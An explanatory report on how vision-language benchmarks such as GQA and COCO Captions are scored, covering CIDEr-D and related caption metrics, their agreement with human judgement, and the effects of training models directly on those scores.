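Published GQA consistency scores for the VLMs of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The dataset's website, Stanford's *Visual Reasoning in the Real World*, still advertises the 2020 competition. Surveys such as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describe the extra scores, but papers about models tend to report only accuracy. For example, *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency* (2025) has its own consistency measure but reports only accuracy on GQA, with scores between 62.35% and 63.12%.

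The extra work is probably part of the reason. To calculate consistency, researchers have to run a model on the unbalanced questions too, and the full set is about 13 times as large as the balanced one. To calculate grounding, they need the model's attention weights, which companies do not usually provide for commercial models, and scene graphs, which GQA's scoring program does not have for test-dev.

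Researchers still use GQA's questions and annotations. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) draws 12,574 questions from test-dev to study whether a model's confidence is justified. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses GQA's question types to build six sets of questions, including questions about comparing attributes or choosing between relations, and examines how models process each set.

Researchers have also built new consistency tests from GQA. *Maintaining Reasoning Consistency in Compositional Visual Question Answering* (Jing, 2022) splits questions into simpler parts to check whether a model's answers agree. For example, a model might answer that there are elephants to the right of the white bird, but then answer "no" when asked whether any bird is visible.

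In *Consistency of Compositional Generalization across Multiple Levels*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) went further and gave credit only if a model answered all three questions in a set correctly. In one set, the questions are whether a stainless steel knife is to the right of a candle in its holder, whether there is a stainless steel knife and a holder, and whether there is a knife and a holder. The first question in each set comes from GQA. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the simpler questions, and volunteers checked them against the image.

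| Model | Accuracy | All three correct | Expected if answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 65.28% | 35.89% | about 27% |
| emu2 (37 billion) | 68.46% | 40.58% | about 32% |
| CFR (at most 0.2 billion, trained on GQA) | 72.95% | 46.46% | about 39% |

The last column multiplies each model's accuracy on the three kinds of question. It is approximate because some questions belong to several sets. All three models scored higher than they would have if their answers were independent. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how hard it is to get all three questions right, and do not mean that the models contradicted themselves more than half the time.

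CFR also did much better on the complicated questions (83.95%) than on the simplest ones (66.87%), while the large models did better on the simplest ones. CFR had trained on GQA's style of question, which may explain why it did best on the questions that GQA's program generated.

The closest measure to GQA's consistency score for recent models comes from Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*. They asked open models GQA questions, kept the ones each model answered correctly, and asked those again in yes/no and multiple-choice form. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and GLM4.1V each failed at least one of the new versions for more than 15% of these questions, and the rate was as high as 26% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. MAC got about 18% of its follow-up questions wrong in 2019, but this does not show that models have failed to improve, because the newer test is stricter and counts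 a mistake on either version as a failure.

Fan and colleagues also measured something close to grounding. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered an open question, 19% of its attention fell on the relevant object, compared with about 12% for the yes/no version and 13% for multiple choice. They then manually increased the attention on the object while keeping the total attention on the image constant, and accuracy on the yes/no and multiple-choice questions rose by about 1.3 points. Where the model attends therefore affects its answers, but this explains only a small part of its errors on GQA.

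A low consistency score on GQA does not show why a model's answers disagree. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) makes this point about measures like GQA's. It also says they don't show which answer is wrong, but GQA's stored answers do identify it. To find the cause of disagreements in its own test, which uses pictures of coloured blocks, the paper compares a model's answers from the image with its answers from a written count of the blocks. When the model had counted correctly and was given its own counts as text, it almost always worked out a related answer correctly. Its direct answers from the picture often disagreed with those counts.

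Evidence on the strongest commercial models comes from other tests. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) gives models a statement about an image and then its negation. Answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro contradicted themselves on fewer than 10% of pairs. Gemini-2.5-Pro, an older model, did so on up to 87%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gave the same answer every time, whatever the image showed.

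## How does COCO Captions turn a description into a number?

VQA v2 and GQA can check a model's answer against stored ones because most answers are a word or two long. This kind of matching does not work for captions, since two people describing the same photograph rarely write the same sentence. Scores on COCO Captions therefore depend heavily on what the people who wrote the reference captions thought a caption should be.

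### The writers' instructions

Chen and colleagues hired the writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Besides the rules on length, names and guesses about the past or future, they told the writers not to begin a caption with "There is" and to leave out anything a person in the picture might say and any details the writers themselves considered unimportant.

These rules define a good caption for the benchmark, but not for every use. A newspaper usually wants the names of the people in a photograph, and someone who cannot see the photograph may want details that the rules exclude. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, note that a caption meant to replace an image has different requirements from one that accompanies it in an article, and that papers often don't state the purpose.

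The rules also produced captions of very similar length, averaging 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2 (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021, *CIDEr-R*). *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes how training on short captions biases a model towards ending its text early.

Every image has five of these captions. Chen and colleagues collected forty for 5,000 randomly chosen test images, because many scoring formulas match human judgement better when they have more reference captions.

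### The official server and the Karpathy split

The official server limited how many times each user could submit captions, which made it harder to tune a model to the private test references.

Most papers use a public substitute, the Karpathy split. The usual reason, given in *Fast Image Caption Generation with Position Alignment* (2019), is that the official test captions are not available. Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2014) set aside 5,000 COCO images for validation and 5,000 for testing in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*. According to TensorFlow, which distributes a copy of the split, both sets come from COCO's official validation images. Papers usually add the other 30,504 validation images to the 82,783 official training images, for a total of 113,287 training images.

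Anyone can download the captions for the public Karpathy split's test images, and researchers can score their models on them as often as they like. COCO Captions and VQA v2 also share their validation photographs, so a captioning model that uses the Karpathy split trains on three quarters of the images in VQA v2's validation set.

The official server may not remain an alternative for long. Chen and colleagues hosted it on CodaLab, a competition platform whose operators announced a phase-out for 2025 and directed organisers to a successor.

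### BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and SPICE

Berger and colleagues reviewed 314 captioning papers and found that the vast majority relied on the same five scores: BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. BLEU and METEOR come from machine translation, and ROUGE from text summarisation.

**BLEU** measures the share of a caption's word sequences that appear in the references. BLEU-4, the most common version, uses sequences of one to four words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference that uses it most, and the score drops if the captions as a whole are too short.

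**METEOR** pairs the words of a caption with the words of a reference, counting synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of the same word as matches. It combines the fraction of words matched in each sentence into a score, then lowers the score if the matches are scattered instead of forming continuous phrases.

**ROUGE-L** finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the caption and the reference, even if other words come between them. The score combines the shares of the caption and the reference that this series covers, with more weight on the reference.

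**SPICE** (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares the content of captions instead of their wording. It uses a parser to turn each caption into a small scene graph. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" becomes six claims: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of it.

Suppose a model writes "a young girl on top of a green court". That caption makes five claims, of which four are in the reference, so its precision is 80%. It covers four of the reference's six claims, so its recall is 67%. SPICE is the harmonic mean of the two, or 0.73. Grammar affects the score only where it causes parsing errors.

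Anderson and colleagues designed SPICE because formulas based on word sequences can overestimate or underestimate how similar two captions are. "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" shares five consecutive words with the caption about the girl, although the pictures have little in common. "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it" describe the same photograph but share no words.

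### How CIDEr-D works

CIDEr-D, the main score for COCO Captions, also compares word sequences, but it gives less weight to common ones such as "on top of a". Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed *CIDEr* to measure how closely a caption matches the way most people describe a picture. The calculation has six steps.

1. Count every sequence of one to four words in the caption and in each reference. "A brown dog catches a frisbee" has six single words, five pairs, four triples and three sequences of four.
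2. Multiply each count by a rarity weight, log(number of images / number of images whose references contain the sequence). A word that appears in the references for every image gets a weight of log(1), or zero.
3. Compare the caption's weighted counts with each reference's, using cosine similarity. This is 1 if the two have the same sequences in the same proportions, and 0 if they share nothing that carries weight.
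4. Clip repeated sequences, so that the caption gets no extra credit for using one more often than the reference does.
5. Multiply by a length penalty, exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between the caption and the reference, in words.
6. Average the results over all the references and the four sequence lengths, and multiply by ten.

For one reference and one sequence length, steps 3 to 5 give:

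similarity = exp(−d²/72) × Σ min(c, r) × r / (|c| × |r|)

Here c and r are the weighted counts of a sequence in the caption and the reference, and the sum runs over all sequences of that length. |c| is the square root of the sum of the caption's squared weighted counts, and |r| is the same for the reference. The 72 is 2σ² from the formula for a bell curve, with σ set to 6 words.

### A worked example

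Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and one of them shows a puppy catching a frisbee. Its only reference caption is "A brown dog catches a frisbee." Two models describe it:

- Model A writes "A brown dog catches a ball", which is wrong.
- Model B writes "A brown puppy catches a frisbee", which is right.

Suppose "a" appears in the references for all 1,000 images, "brown" and "dog" for 100 images each, and "catches", "frisbee", "ball" and "puppy" for 10 each. With base-10 logarithms, the weights of these three groups are 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The base doesn't matter because it cancels out in the cosine similarity.

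For single words, the reference's squared weights add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. Model A's caption shares "brown", "dog" and "catches" with the reference, which contribute 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and its squared weights also add up to 10. Its similarity is 6 / √(10 × 10) = 0.60. Model B's caption shares "brown", "catches" and "frisbee", which contribute 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and its squared weights add up to 13, so its similarity is 9 / √(10 × 13) = 0.79.

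To keep the arithmetic short, suppose all the longer sequences are equally rare. The similarity is then just the share of sequences that match.

| Sequence length | Model A (wrong) | Model B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 2 words | 4 of 5 match: 0.80 | 3 of 5 match: 0.60 |
| 3 words | 3 of 4 match: 0.75 | 1 of 4 match: 0.25 |
| 4 words | 2 of 3 match: 0.67 | 0 of 3 match: 0.00 |
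| Average | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| CIDEr-D (average × 10) | 7.0 | 4.1 |

All three sentences have six words, so the length penalty does not apply. The wrong caption scores much higher because its mistake is the last word, which prevents only one sequence of each length from matching, while the synonym in the middle of the correct caption prevents up to three.

The gap would be even larger if no reference contained "puppy". Public code such as aac-metrics' *Source code for aac_metrics.functional.cider_d* treats a sequence missing from all the references as if it appeared in one image's references, which gives it the highest possible weight. That would raise the weight of "puppy" from 2 to 3 and lower Model B's single-word similarity from 0.79 to 0.67.

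A real COCO image has at least five references, and CIDEr-D averages over them. If the other four shared no weighted words or phrases with either caption, the scores would fall to 1.4 and 0.8. More references usually help a caption that uses a correct synonym, since one of the other writers may have used it too.

The rarity weights come from the test set's references, so the same caption for the same photograph can get different scores in different test sets. The aac-metrics code does not score a single image, because every sequence in the references would appear for 100% of the images and have a weight of zero.

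### Clipping and the length penalty

The original CIDEr had neither clipping nor a length penalty. Vedantam and colleagues added both in CIDEr-D because they expected people to optimise models for the score, which could produce captions that score well but read badly. Researchers did later train captioning models with CIDEr as the reward, as *The Devil is in the EOS* describes.

Without clipping, the nonsense caption "frisbee frisbee frisbee frisbee frisbee frisbee" would have a single-word similarity of 0.63 to the reference above, slightly higher than that of "A brown dog catches a ball". Clipping gives credit for only one "frisbee", which lowers the similarity to 0.11.

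CIDEr-D also does not reduce words to their stems. The original formula counted both "fishes" and "fishing" as "fish", so a model could use the wrong form of a word without lowering its score.

The length penalty is mild for small differences and severe for large ones:

| Difference in length | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 word | 99% |
| 2 words | 95% |
| 5 words | 71% |
| 10 words | 25% |
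| 20 words | 0.4% |

The references average 10.5 words, so a 30-word description loses more than 99% of its score against a typical reference, however accurate it is. A description that was too short by the same number of words would lose just as much.

CIDEr-D's length penalty depends on the number of extra or missing words, whatever the length of the reference. Dos Santos and colleagues found that this works for COCO, where lengths hardly vary, but not for Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram, which average 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8. When they trained models to maximise CIDEr-D on those descriptions, the models padded their captions with repeated words to reach the expected length. Their alternative, CIDEr-R, uses a penalty of exp(−d²/r²), where d is the difference in length and r is the length of the reference. A five-word difference then leaves 78% of the score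 for a 10-word reference and 98% for a 40-word one.

### Why people score only 0.85

CIDEr-D includes a multiplication by ten, so the highest possible score is 10, which a caption can reach only if all the references are identical to it. Many papers multiply the score again by 100. Karpathy and Fei-Fei, for example, list their model's score as 66.0 in a table and as 0.66 in the text. Copying the caption of the most similar training photograph scored 38.3 on the table's scale.

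The human scores in the table below come from one extra caption for each test image, which Chen and colleagues scored as if a model had written it. Models have since passed the human CIDEr-D score. One that dos Santos and colleagues trained in 2021 scored about 1.2 on a test set of 5,000 images.

| Score | People, 5 references | People, 40 references | How the references count |
|---|---|---|---|
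| BLEU-4 | 0.217 | 0.471 | a match in any reference earns credit |
| METEOR | 0.252 | 0.335 | best-matching reference |
| ROUGE-L | 0.484 | 0.626 | best match among the references |
| CIDEr-D | 0.854 | 0.910 | average over all references |

The human BLEU-4 score more than doubles with more references because the caption is more likely to resemble one of them. CIDEr-D averages over the references, so adding more does not raise it in the same way, and it rises by only 7%. Even that increase may have other causes, since the 40-reference score covers a different selection of images and uses different rarity weights.

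Averaging also gives an unusual caption a low score even if it is accurate. Vedantam and colleagues took 48 human captions of a photograph of a man fishing and ranked each by its CIDEr similarity to the other 47. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" came first, and "A lone fisherman sits in a canoe with a pole in the water" came 46th.

Chen and colleagues used a simple model of word choice to explain how much people's captions differ. Let p be the probability that a person uses a certain word when the thing it describes is in the picture. For "elephant", p is high because few people would leave an elephant out of a caption and the word has no common alternative. For "bright", p is low because people often leave brightness out or use another adjective for it.

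The model gives two predictions for a new caption compared with k references. Recall, the share of the references' uses of a word that the new caption repeats, is p. Precision, the share of the new caption's uses that the references support, is:

precision = kp / (kp + (1 − p)^k)

Precision here counts a supported use of a word once for every reference that contains it. Suppose nine in ten people would write "elephant" and one in ten would write "bright". With four references, the predicted precision is almost 100% for "elephant" but 38% for "bright". A person who writes "bright" about a bright room is therefore often counted as wrong. The chance that no reference contains "bright" is 66% with four references, 59% with five and 1.5% with forty.

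The model assumes that p is the same for every picture, which is unlikely to be true of "bright". Its curve still closely matched the precision and recall that Chen and colleagues measured for 1,000 words.

### How well CIDEr matched human judgement

Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr on photographs from an older collection, gathering 50 captions for each. They showed people a reference caption and two candidates, without the photograph, and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. They repeated this with 48 references for each pair and took the candidate chosen most often as the human choice. CIDEr gave that candidate the higher score in 84% of 4,000 pairs.

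They compared this with 76% for BLEU-1, which uses only single words, and 74% for a simple version of ROUGE. But those formulas used five references and CIDEr used 48, so part of the gain came from the extra references. Most COCO images have only five references, and Anderson et al. and Berger et al. later repeated the test with five.

| Pair of captions | CIDEr, 48 references (Vedantam and colleagues) | CIDEr, 5 references (Anderson and colleagues) | CIDEr, 5 references (Berger and colleagues) |
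|---|---|---|---|
| Two human captions of the photograph | 71.8% | 61.9% | 65.6% |
| Two human captions, one of a different photograph | 99.7% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| One human and one machine caption | 92.1% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Two machine captions | 72.2% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| All pairs | 84% | 78.9% | 79.8% |

With five references, METEOR did slightly better than CIDEr in both repetitions, with 80.8% and 80.4%, and BLEU-1 was only about two points behind. Most of CIDEr's successes were on easy pairs, such as those in which one caption described the wrong photograph. Benchmarks are mainly used to compare machine captions with one another, and on pairs of machine captions CIDEr matched the human choice about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

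People do not agree perfectly on this task either. In another experiment, Vedantam and colleagues used half of the references to establish the human choice and the other half to predict it. People predicted it correctly for 90% of the pairs and CIDEr for 82%. On clip-art scenes, people scored 83% and CIDEr 82%.

Errors on single captions matter less when a score averages thousands of captions. Vedantam and colleagues also compared five captioning systems on 100 photographs, and the share of comparisons each system won under CIDEr correlated at 0.98 with the share it won among human judges. But five systems are too few to show how well CIDEr ranks systems of similar quality, and its ranking of two versions of the same system differed from the judges' ranking.

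All these results are for the original CIDEr. The evidence for CIDEr-D is that it ranks captions similarly to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

The participants were also judging a caption's similarity to a reference, which is not the same as its quality. When Vedantam and colleagues showed people the photograph and asked which caption was better, people often preferred the longer one.

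## Does a higher COCO Captions score mean a better caption?

The COCO project held a captioning competition in spring 2015 that let researchers compare automatic scores with human opinion. Each team could submit results at most five times, and the organisers ranked the entries by CIDEr. Human judges then rated the 15 most promising entries, along with captions that people had written. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), whose Google team shared first place with a Microsoft team, describe the outcome in *Show and Tell*. The CIDEr scores below use the ×100 scale of most papers.

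| Measure | Best of the top five systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr (5 references) | 94.3 | 85.4 |
| Captions that judges rated at least as good as a human one | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Captions that passed as human-written | 32.2% | 67.5% |
| Correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.15 | 4.84 |
| Detail, from 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 3.43 |

Judges ranked captions written by people first, but those captions came eighth on CIDEr. Using more references did not fix this mismatch. With 40 reference captions per image, the human captions ranked sixth on CIDEr and 13th out of 16 on BLEU-4.

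CIDEr was more reliable for comparing the systems with one another than with people. The Google system had the highest CIDEr score, and the judges ranked it joint first. But CIDEr also wrongly ranked its captions above those written by people.

### Copying captions from other photographs

Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, tested a system that could not write captions at all. It worked in three steps:

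1. Find the 80 training photographs most similar to the test photograph, using an image-recognition network adapted to predict common caption words.
2. Collect their 400 captions.
3. Choose the caption with the highest average CIDEr-D similarity to the 200 others closest to it.

The result is a typical sentence for that kind of scene, such as "A baseball player holding a bat on a field." These copied captions scored 88.6 on the official test, above the human score and second among the eight systems compared. Copying from the single most similar photograph had scored only 38.3.

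Human judges rated the copied captions at least as good as a human-written one 26.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for a Microsoft system that wrote its own. Yet the two systems had similar CIDEr scores on the validation photographs, 90 and 92.

Devlin and colleagues also tried choosing the caption by BLEU instead of CIDEr. This lowered the CIDEr score from 90 to 85, but the judges liked the captions slightly more, at 27.6%. Choosing by CIDEr had therefore raised the score by five points without the judges liking the captions any more.

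Copying works because many COCO test photographs closely resemble training photographs. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of their original system's top captions appeared word for word in the training set. After they changed how the system searched for captions, the figure fell to 60%.

Devlin and colleagues also sorted the test photographs into ten groups by their similarity to the training set. Copying scored higher on BLEU than the Microsoft system for the most familiar photographs and lower for the least familiar. A score averaged over all the photographs hides this difference, so it is poor evidence that a model can describe an unusual scene.

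### Training on the score itself

Captioning models normally learn by predicting the next word of a reference caption. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, added a second stage that trained the model to raise its CIDEr-D score directly. For each training photograph:

1. The model writes a caption by always choosing the likeliest next word. Suppose it scores 90.
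2. The model writes another caption by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. Suppose this one scores 110.
3. Training makes the words of the second caption more likely, in proportion to the difference of 20 points. If the second caption had scored 70, training would have made its words less likely.

The method is "self-critical" because the model's own normal output sets the standard that the random caption has to beat.

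Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score of a simple system from 90.9 to 106.3 on the Karpathy test split, and that of a stronger one from 97.9 to 113.7. On the official server, a combination of four models scored 114.7, almost ten points above the previous best. The simple system's BLEU-4 score rose from 28.6 to 31.9, and its METEOR score from 24.1 to 25.5. The gains in BLEU-4 and METEOR are some evidence of a general improvement, though all three metrics compare captions with the same references. When Rennie and colleagues trained the simple system on METEOR instead, its METEOR score rose to 25.9 but its CIDEr score fell to 80.5.

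Much of the gain from an early version of the method came from ending captions with fragments such as "with a" and "and a", despite CIDEr-D's clipping and length penalty. Rennie and colleagues fixed this by counting the end of the sentence as a word. A caption that stops after "with a" then contains a sequence that is missing from the references, which lowers its score.

Training on CIDEr became common practice. *mPLUG* (2022) describes a model that scored 141.0 after ordinary fine-tuning on COCO and 155.1 after five more passes through the training data with CIDEr as the reward. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) proposes a successor to the self-critical method.

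A gain of 14 points is larger than most gaps between rival models, so two scores are comparable only if both models had this extra training or neither did. Some tables show which models trained on CIDEr. *VAST* (2023), for example, marks their scores with an asterisk.

### How high the scores have gone

The mPLUG score of 155.1 is among the highest published. All the models below except Gemma 3 had fine-tuning on COCO captions.

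| Model | Training | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG (2022) | fine-tuned, then trained on CIDEr | 155.1 |
| OFA (2022) | fine-tuned, then trained on CIDEr | 154.9 |
| PaLI-X (2023), 55 billion parameters | fine-tuned | 149.2 |
| PaliGemma 2 (2024), 3 billion parameters | fine-tuned | 143.4 |
| Gemma 3 (2025), 27 billion parameters | pre-trained only | 116 |

The figures come from *mPLUG*, *OFA* (2022), *PaLI-X* (2023), *PaliGemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The Gemma 3 score comes from a validation split and the first three from the Karpathy test split, so small differences mean little. Still, the fine-tuned PaliGemma 2 scored 27 points higher than the newer Gemma 3 model, which is nine times its size. The smaller versions of Gemma 3, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, scored 102 and 111.

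Researchers also still test newer general-purpose models on the Karpathy split. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) includes Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B in its COCO results.

Fine-tuning partly teaches style. *Hyperdimensional Cross-Modal Alignment of Frozen Language and Image Models* (2026) describes a captioning system whose output goes through BART, a text-only model trained to rewrite the system's captions to resemble COCO's. This rewriting raised the CIDEr scores of two versions of the system by 34.2 and 43.5 points, although BART had no access to the images. BART may have corrected some common mistakes by guessing, but most of the gain probably came from wording.

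### Why an accurate long description scores badly

General-purpose models usually write longer captions than COCO's annotators did. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) asked several models to "Briefly describe the image", then repeated the test with each model's default prompt, such as "What is the content of the image?" They scored the captions with CIDEr and newer measures such as PAC-S++, which compares a caption with the photograph and needs no reference captions.

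| Captions by | Prompt | Average words | CIDEr | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | brief | 10.2 | 142.2 | 0.721 |
| InstructBLIP | default | 43.3 | 2.8 | 0.738 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | brief | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.707 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | default | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3.2 | brief | 22.2 | 46.0 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 | default | 31.4 | 30.5 | 0.736 |
| People | – | 10.4 | 87.6 | 0.710 |

InstructBLIP's CIDEr score on the same photographs fell by 98% when the prompt changed, while its PAC-S++ score rose slightly.

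CIDEr-D's length penalty explains most of the collapse, since it removes 99.6% of the score for 20 extra words. Extra words also lower the similarity before the penalty applies. Suppose a 50-word description contains a 10-word reference word for word, plus 40 other accurate words, and that no word repeats and all are equally rare. Its single-word similarity falls from 1 to 10 / √(50 × 10), or 0.45. The penalty then removes almost all of that, although the description includes everything in the reference.

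*X-Fusion* (2025) reports the same effect. Long captions by the model InternVL had a CIDEr score of only 0.00001 against COCO's human captions. The newer measures have problems too. In the paper's examples, a long, informative caption and a short, poor one both scored fairly high on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, and on CLIP score, which compares a text with an image.

### What people prefer in detailed captions

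*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,522 human votes on detailed descriptions written by 14 models and by people. Annotators saw a photograph with two descriptions and chose the better one or declared a tie. Their guidelines stressed accuracy and coverage of important details, with strict penalties for invented objects. If two descriptions were otherwise equally good, annotators marked down one that was noticeably too long.

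The results differed sharply from those of 2015. GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, matched or beat the human writers. Most open models were well behind.

Cheng and colleagues then checked how often automatic measures agreed with the votes. They also ranked the models by each measure and calculated the correlation with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

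| Way of choosing the better caption | Agreement with individual votes | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.279 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.424 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| Always choose the longer one | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with a human reference | 62.7% | 0.943 |
| Another human annotator | 68.3% | – |

Picking at random among the three outcomes would agree with the votes a third of the time, so CIDEr did little better than chance. It did worse than choosing the longer text, and its ranking of the models had a slight negative correlation with the ranking from the votes.

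This result is about detailed descriptions, and it doesn't show that CIDEr fails on COCO. The photographs came from DOCCI, a newer collection with long human descriptions, while CIDEr was designed for short captions with many references. But models now usually give detailed descriptions when people ask about a picture, and CIDEr is a poor guide to the quality of those descriptions.

The study also shows that matching more votes on individual captions doesn't guarantee a more accurate ranking of models. Always choosing the longer caption matched the votes slightly more often than METEOR did, but it ranked the models less accurately because it consistently favoured those that write longer captions. GPT-4o's errors as a judge were less biased towards particular models, so more of them cancelled out over many comparisons.

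### Whether a caption can replace the photograph

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how useful captions are instead of which ones are preferred. A vision-language model captions a picture, then a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers multiple-choice questions about the picture using only the caption. If the caption leaves out the colour of a car, the text-only model can't answer a question about it, however well the caption is written.

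The test has 33,027 questions about 657 images, which include photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. Yang and colleagues removed questions that a text-only model could often answer without a caption. A correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero. Choosing "Cannot answer from the caption" scores slightly more than guessing would on average, so a caption that omits something is penalized less than one that misleads.

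Models that are almost equal at answering questions about an image can differ greatly in how well they describe it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 1.1 points apart when they answered questions from the images, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen answered using only their captions. The paper's abstract reports a gap of up to 32% between "nearly identical" models, but the closest figure in its results is 32.3 points, between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which were already about nine points apart when answering from the images.

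Longer captions scored much higher, up to a point. When Yang and colleagues asked for "a very short caption", the models wrote 21 words on average, twice as many as COCO's annotators. Asking them to describe the image in detail produced 317 words and raised scores by about 34 points. Asking for a "very long" description produced 471 words and added less than half a point.

Short captions also hid differences between models. Seven models appear in the published results for both the short and the detailed prompt:

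| Model | Very short caption | Detailed caption |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 60.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.9 | 81.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 54.3 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 79.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 53.3 | 77.8 |
| NVLM-D-72B | 48.7 | 71.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.1 | 66.0 |

The gap between the best and worst of the seven models is 14 points with short captions and 18 with detailed ones. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B almost doubles, from 7 points to 13. A test of one-sentence captions can measure little of what a model recognizes in an image.

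OpenAI models wrote CaptionQA's questions, and GPT-5 helped to check them, so the test may favour GPT-5's way of describing things. It also doesn't score how easy a caption is to read, so it can't replace human judges for captions that people will read.

### Guesses from the setting

A model can often name an object or describe a person correctly by guessing from the surroundings, because COCO mostly shows everyday things in their usual places. Rennie and colleagues tested their systems on photographs from another collection that show things in unusual places, such as a boat beside a building and a red car in water.

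Some of their systems summarised the whole photograph once, while others used attention to focus on different parts of it while generating the caption. The systems without attention tended to name objects that usually go with the setting. They described the boat beside the building as "a couple of bikes parked next to each other" or "a scooter parked in front of a building", and the car in the water as a boat or a surfboard. An attention system trained on CIDEr identified both objects correctly, with the captions "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building" and "a red car is in the water with a city".

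On COCO itself, the same attention system scored 114.7, compared with 110.4 for the better of the others. Rennie and colleagues wrote that all their systems produced captions of similar quality on COCO photographs. Yet systems about four points apart on COCO differed in whether they recognised the boat or invented bicycles.

The captions for the car in the water also include a guess about gender. Rennie and colleagues printed the five most likely captions from each of two systems that did not use attention. Before training on CIDEr, nine of the ten captions mentioned "a person" and one "a man". Afterwards, all ten mentioned "a man". The average probability that the simpler system gave to each word of its top caption also rose from about 43% to 88%, although the caption was still wrong.

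The scoring rewards this kind of guessing. Suppose a model can't tell whether a surfer is a man or a woman, 80% of the surfers in the data are men, and the annotators always write "man" or "woman". Writing "man" matches the references for 80% of the photographs, and "person" matches none. A model that maximises its score will therefore call every such surfer a man, and be wrong about all the women.

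It's impossible to tell from one photograph how often this happens, and the change was smaller on another picture, of someone holding a tiny giraffe. For that picture, 11 of the 15 captions by systems trained on CIDEr still included "a person".

CIDEr does not measure either kind of guess separately. To measure invented objects, researchers use the CHAIR score, which checks the objects a caption names against the reference captions and the objects labelled in the photograph. As Sarto and colleagues note, CHAIR covers only COCO's fixed list of objects and their synonyms, so it would miss an invented object outside that list.

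### The case for CIDEr

CIDEr still works reasonably well for short captions, the kind it was designed for. Sarto and colleagues compared many measures with human ratings of such captions, using a correlation that is 100 when a measure ranks the captions in the same order as people do. On Polaris, a set of 131,000 judgements that includes captions from ten models, CIDEr scored 52.1 and CLIP-S, which compares the caption with the photograph, scored 52.3. Polos scored highest, at 57.8, but it had the advantage of being trained on human judgements from Polaris. On Nebula, a larger collection of the same kind, CIDEr scored 48.1 and CLIP-S 46.9.

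The gap is wider on other data. On an older set of expert ratings, CIDEr scored 43.9 and the best measure 58.4.

CIDEr is also better than the other traditional formulas at detecting a wrong object. The FOIL test replaces one word in a COCO caption with a mistake. CIDEr scored the original higher 85.7% of the time, compared with 75.5% for SPICE and 54.6% for ROUGE. Guessing would get 50%, and the best newer measure got 97.3%. This is easier than comparing two differently worded captions, since only the wrong word differs.

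PAC-S++ also mostly agrees with CIDEr's ranking of specialist captioning systems. Sarto and colleagues list ten systems, with CIDEr scores from 97.2 to 146.0 (BLIP-2). PAC-S++ puts them in the same order except for two neighbouring pairs, and the systems in each pair differ by less than a point on CIDEr. This agreement is not fully independent evidence, because many of the newer measures were trained on COCO-style captions. But it suggests that the gains on CIDEr over those years did not come only from copying the annotators' phrasing.

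BLIP-2 is 58 points ahead of the human captions on CIDEr but only barely ahead on PAC-S++, at 0.719 to 0.710. *VCRScore* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small study. OFA beat human captions on CIDEr by 191.8 to 152.1, but people rated the human captions slightly higher, at 0.886 to 0.865. CIDEr scores above human level therefore seem to come more from matching typical wording than from better captions.

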